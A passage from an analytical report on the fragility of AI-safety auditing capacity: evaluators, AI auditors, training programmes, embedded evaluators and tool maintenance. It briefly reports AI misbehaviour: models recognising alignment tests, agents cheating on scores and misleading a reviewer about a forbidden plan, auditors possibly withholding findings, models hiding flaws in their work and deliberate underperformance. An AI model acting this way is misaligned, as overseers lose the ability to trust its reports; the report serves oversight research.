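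A competent engineer could probably already keep the routine part of the work going. The engineer could run saved tests on each new model, and use AI agents to train out familiar failures and to search transcripts for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already described. Such a search worked when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, and writing that checklist required someone who knew what to ask.

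Saved tests would gradually lose their value. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a November 2026 experiment described in METR's *Notes*, investigator agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A newcomer who inherited last year's tests could therefore get good results from a model that had recognised them all as tests.

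Cost might also be a problem. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used about $2,400 of AI assistance a day in October 2026 at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. METR's team at OpenAI had free credits worth about as much per person as the heaviest users consumed. An engineer paying those prices from a small grant would do far less.

Checking the results of automated alignment research would be harder than producing them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could go wrong even without sabotage by the AI, because much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. People and AI agents could both miss the same systematic error and become convinced that a model was safe. The paper sets aside research that plainly fails, since everyone would know that it had. Its case rests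 on argument rather than experiment, and applies less to the ten failures in Anthropic's study, where benchmarks decided what had worked, but fully to questions such as whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

Models also don't reliably point out flaws in their own work. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring errors that it had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked about them directly. Ryan Greenblatt attributes this to training, which can penalise a model for pointing out problems in its own output. An expert who knows what to ask can get round this. A beginner could ask an AI agent to suggest questions, but *AuditBench*'s auditor was bad at thinking of the right hypothesis.

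### If the AI auditor is cut off or misaligned

If an AI company withdrew its models, outside evaluators would lose the AI auditors that run on them as well as models to test. *AuditBench*'s auditor and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study all ran on Claude models, so if Anthropic had withdrawn access, none of them would have worked until somebody adapted the software to another model.

Models that anyone can download are the obvious backup, as they were for Hugging Face's staff in July. A group worried about losing its provider could store such a model with its tools and test it on *AuditBench* in advance. The group could then keep auditing open models, but the backup would not help with a closed model, whose developer decides who may examine it and for how long. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the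 text. METR assessed whether the model would speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

Outsiders would probably also be using weaker models than the ones they most needed to check. According to The Indian Express, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from internal models that it has not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its assessors found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, so successors to today's evaluators would have to ask the company for it again.

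A misaligned auditor would be worse than none if people trusted it. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents and the monitors that checked them all ran on Opus 4.8. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

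Using a model from a different company as the auditor should reduce the chance that it shares the target's blind spots, but only partly, because the companies train on similar text with similar methods. Planted behaviours offer a further check, since an auditor that fails to report them is either incapable or withholding what it found. But if models can recognise tests of their alignment, a misaligned auditor might report every planted behaviour and still withhold a real one.

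The remaining safeguard is for people to read some of the raw transcripts. If an auditor omitted a serious problem that appeared in 1% of them, a person who read 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A person could read 300 short conversations in a few days, but transcripts like those in the Hugging Face case are far too long for that. The reader would also have to recognise the problem.

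## Training programmes, new centres and open-source tools

Newcomers mostly learn to recognise AI misalignment on short, selective training programmes. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored programmes the most common route into a research job for people outside the field. The best-known full-time programmes are in Berkeley, London and Cambridge, so they train newcomers mainly where the field is already established.

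The largest training programme is MATS, which pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills behind safety research, had 571 applicants for its summer course, which 26 people finished. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds four months of research supervised by Anthropic staff, accepts around 1.6% of applicants, according to Larkin's directory. With this many applicants, the field is not held back by a shortage of interested beginners.

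### Where the graduates go

MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. That is about 350 people, equivalent to a third of the roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical staff in McAleese's count. The two figures are based on different definitions, but one programme's choice of mentors and applicants has evidently had a lot of influence on who works in the field. This could lead separate teams to share assumptions and miss the same problem, although the twelve-week programme may be too short to make everyone think alike.

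MATS alumni spread out across employers. About 10% have co-founded an organisation, such as Apollo Research. Among graduates of the early cohorts, MATS found three who described their work as making AI more capable, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

The Anthropic programme supplies staff to its sponsor more directly. It started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety, and that it has helped many others to do such work elsewhere. The fellows who joined Anthropic probably number 50 to 70, a large group compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there. The programme has therefore produced new experts, but it has also increased the number who would lose their access if Anthropic changed course.

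Adding up every programme's graduates would count many people twice, because some people appear at several points in this pipeline. Marius Hobbhahn came through MATS, runs Apollo Research and spoke in two different weeks of ARENA's summer course. MATS recruits mentors from Apollo, and ARENA lists MATS, Apollo, METR and the UK institute among the places its alumni have gone.

It would also credit the programmes with people who were already on their way into the field. Eight of the 26 who finished ARENA's summer course had previous experience in AI safety. Six left with full-time safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course began. The course spent one week on evaluating language models, and participants rated their skill at this 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. They can presumably build and run tests much better than before, but nobody has checked whether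 they could work out why an unfamiliar agent misbehaved.

### How many beginners a senior researcher can teach

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what stopped them from growing. For technical teams, the main obstacle they named was a shortage of senior people to supervise junior ones. Even with enough money, each senior researcher could mentor only a few beginners before the quality of supervision fell. Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and trusted recommendations from colleagues they knew more than publications or interviews. This is a sensible way to avoid bad hires, but it makes the field hard to enter for capable researchers in places like Warsaw or Seoul who haven't worked with anyone in Berkeley.

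MATS was asking for donations when it published these findings, and a shortage of trained people strengthens its case for funding. But METR's trouble filling well-paid posts also suggests a shortage. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that he believed one person there had 18 direct reports. This suggests that a company can grow faster than its supply of managers, at least for a while. Some large organisations also told MATS that their own headcount rules had stopped them from hiring, even though they had room for more people.

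AI tools may make the shortage worse. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If employers stop hiring beginners because AI can do their work, fewer people will gain the experience to check the AI.

The number of surviving teachers would largely determine how fast the field recovered from a disaster. As an illustration, if each senior investigator could bring two beginners up to their own level every three years, and nobody left, the number of senior investigators would triple in that time. A field with 100 surviving senior investigators would have 300 after three years, but a field with 12 would need nearly nine years to reach 300. The roughly 100 people who mentor each MATS cohort, some of whom work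 on policy, may therefore matter more to recovery than a much larger number of recent graduates.

Longer placements might increase the number of senior researchers. MATS now offers residencies of six months to two years to up to 30 researchers a year who have their own research plans. The residencies pay $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in Berkeley, London or Washington, so the scheme will do more to add experienced researchers than to spread them across more places.

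### When a new centre can audit a model

A government can open an AI institute within months, but to audit a frontier model unaided, a team would need people who can design behavioural tests, analyse a model's internals and reconstruct incidents. It would also need the model itself, enough computing power and the freedom to publish. No team outside the AI companies seems to meet all these requirements. METR relies on the companies for access and computing credits, and most other groups have only some of the skills.

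The UK institute comes closest. Besides its evaluators, it has a team that works on interpretability and on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Joseph Bloom, another MATS alumnus, heads that team, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The team's recent work includes the auditing game in which people failed to identify deliberately underperforming models. But the institute tests unreleased models only when companies agree.

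The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand access to them. Most national institutes lack these powers, though they probably have more experience. The Commission's AI Office receives technical assistance from METR, a Berkeley organisation that also works with the UK institute. This assistance may be minor, but if it is important, a disaster in Berkeley would weaken the AI Office too.

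Elsewhere, the main effort to spread capacity is an international network of government institutes, which started in November 2024. Its founding members included Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Kenya, Canada and France. Members can share methods and test models together, which lets them learn with few resources, but joining does not give them access to unreleased models.

University groups and smaller institutes can do more with models that anyone can download than with closed ones, because they can read activations, retrain the model and teach students without asking a company's permission. This work gives them real practice at diagnosis, and a group in Singapore or Paris could continue it after losing contact with groups in California.

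New centres also have no established method to copy. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that groups of interacting agents are harder still. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. This strengthens the case for opening a few centres with different methods rather than many small offices that all run the same tests, since one centre might find what the others miss.

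### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. These promises address the lack of access, which has restricted outsiders most.

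Anthropic has gone furthest so far in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without the company's approval, with limited redactions of, for example, customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

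At first, such schemes mostly draw on the existing pool, and the same small group evaluates different companies. Between late September and early November 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of a Claude model, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. For that test, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses.

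In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. METR wants only the most serious cases investigated in depth. Jacob Krell, who had said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

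Accenture, a large consulting company, could enlarge the pool. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as the first embedded evaluator and that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, far more than METR's $71 million. But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could probably train auditors faster than any non-profit, but it would have more to lose from publishing a damaging report about a business partner.

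Non-profits have the opposite difficulty. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so its growth depends on donations. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University says the field needs a workable business model. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, may help create one, because auditors could count on some demand even if the companies lost interest. It could also lead to shallow audits if there are too few people to do thorough ones. Someone who finishes a training programme in spring 2027 will have less than a year of experience when the requirement begins.

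Embedding should still improve the pool of experts even before it grows, because METR's six researchers will learn how a company trains and monitors its models, which outsiders rarely see. That knowledge will spread if METR rotates the posts and sends people back to teach their colleagues, but it will remain about as concentrated as before if the same six stay for years.

### Tools that depend on one or two developers

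Anyone can copy open-source tools, so they seem the part of detection capacity most likely to survive a disaster, but they still need people to fix bugs and adapt the code to new models. Software engineers measure this dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck, hence the name) for a project to stall.

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino, Passos and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They used each file's history of changes to identify its main authors. They then removed the developer who had authored the most files, then the next, until more than half of the files had no remaining author. In 65% of the projects, removing one or two developers was enough. The measure is rough, as about half of the answers at least partly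 agreed with the estimate when the researchers asked the projects' developers.

Losing those people is often fatal to a project, but not always. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315, or 16%, that had lost all their core developers. New developers took over 128 of these, or 41%, mostly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official version of the code.

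There seem to be no published truck factors for the main tools for auditing AI models, but at least one of these tools has survived a change of leadership. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created TransformerLens, which lets researchers read and change the activations of open models. Joseph Bloom later maintained it, and Bryce Meyer took over from him. ARENA teaches TransformerLens to every class, so many people could in principle take over maintaining it.

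Petri, which Anthropic uses for many of its behavioural audits, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows stay for only four months, so the people who wrote a tool may soon be working on something else. But Anthropic depends on Petri, so it has a good reason to maintain it. If the company stopped maintaining it, outside users could copy the code and do so themselves.

The UK institute developed Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. METR switched to it for the January 2026 update of its task-length measurements. Sharing one framework saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but a serious bug could affect evaluators at both organisations at the same time. Having many users also makes it more likely that someone would take over Inspect if the institute stopped maintaining it, since the 2019 study found that the people who took over projects were usually users.

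AI agents can probably do much of the routine maintenance by now. People who know when a tool's results are misleading would be harder to replace, and the truck factor does not measure that knowledge.

### The case for keeping experts together

The first advantage of concentration is that people learn faster from colleagues nearby. Participants in ARENA's summer course rated working in a shared AI safety office in London at 9.4 out of 10, although four complained that it was too crowded to concentrate. Many said they had learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. A high rating doesn't prove that people learned more, but the experience of British laboratories, which needed personal contact to get their lasers working, also suggests that proximity helps.

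Beginners probably benefit most, since the loss of good professors in 1930s Germany hurt students more than it hurt established scientists. If AI safety is similar, it makes sense to train beginners together and much less sense to keep experienced people in the same city afterwards.

Security is another argument for concentration, since every organisation with access to unreleased models is a possible target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes that they reached no sensitive information. If each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, ten independent evaluators would have an 18% chance of at least one. The arrangement at Anthropic, where METR's researchers use the company's laptops and systems, partly addresses this risk. Several organisations could send people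 without holding the model themselves, although they would depend on the company to let them in.

The AI companies also have better access to the strongest models. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist, argues for distributing safety work but concedes that interpretability needs model internals, saved versions from training and computing power, most of which only the companies have. They also pay more and can see attack patterns across all their users.

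The essay replies that other dangerous industries put safety staff wherever people use the technology. American banks, for example, must have independent staff check the financial models they use, including those built by other companies. Airlines have their own safety departments and don't leave safety entirely to the aircraft manufacturer.

This is a good argument for spreading detection, as Hugging Face's security staff show, but a weaker one for spreading diagnosis. A hospital could notice that its AI system was giving some patients worse advice, but would need the developer or a specialist to find out why. Many of the people now in such roles are also not technical. In a survey of more than 670 professionals that the essay cites, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but about half of the people doing so were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments.

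### Cheap precautions

Several measures would make the current pool less fragile without new institutes or hundreds of new experts. They protect against different losses, so funding one doesn't remove the need for the others.

| Measure | Most useful after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching each rare skill to a second person | Deaths, illness or resignations | Takes up experts' time now |
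| Written procedures | A loss that leaves beginners time to study | Leave out what experts do without noticing |
| Archived models, tools and transcripts | The loss of a site or a provider | Companies must agree, and extra copies can leak |
| Reserve funding | The collapse of a donor | Cannot replace people who have died |
| Rehearsed handovers | The sudden absence of a key team | Cover only the situations somebody chose to rehearse |

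Cross-training is probably the most cost-effective protection against losing people. If half of the pool disappeared at random, training a second person in a skill that only one person has now would halve the chance of losing that skill. If all 35 people at METR spent 5% of their time learning a colleague's specialty, this would cost less than two full-time salaries, or at most about $0.9 million a year at the top of METR's pay range. Ideally, the second person would work in another city and for another employer.

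Reserve funding costs more, but donors can provide it without taking any of the experts' time. Six months of salaries for all of METR would cost at most $8.8 million on the same assumption. The money should not be held in AI shares, because a crash in those shares could both create the need for the reserve and wipe it out.

Procedures and archives are easy to produce, but also easy to overrate until somebody tries to use them. A rehearsal would show what is missing. For example, OpenAI could give its saved Hugging Face transcripts to engineers who had not followed the case, and ask them to work out the agents' motive without help from the original investigators. Evaluators could also spend a week working without their usual AI provider. A failed rehearsal would take a few weeks' work and identify a gap while the people who could fill it were still available.

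In the MATS interviews, people wanted mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow, covering qualities such as judgment and independence. This would help with emergency hiring, because employers now depend on personal recommendations. If a disaster killed the people who give them, employers might not know about capable survivors. A shared record of who had done which kind of investigation would avoid this, provided someone kept a copy outside Berkeley and London.

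The easiest precaution is for the maintainers of each important tool to give a trusted developer at another organisation permission to publish new versions. Granting this permission takes a few minutes, and lacking it was one of the main obstacles for people trying to rescue abandoned projects.
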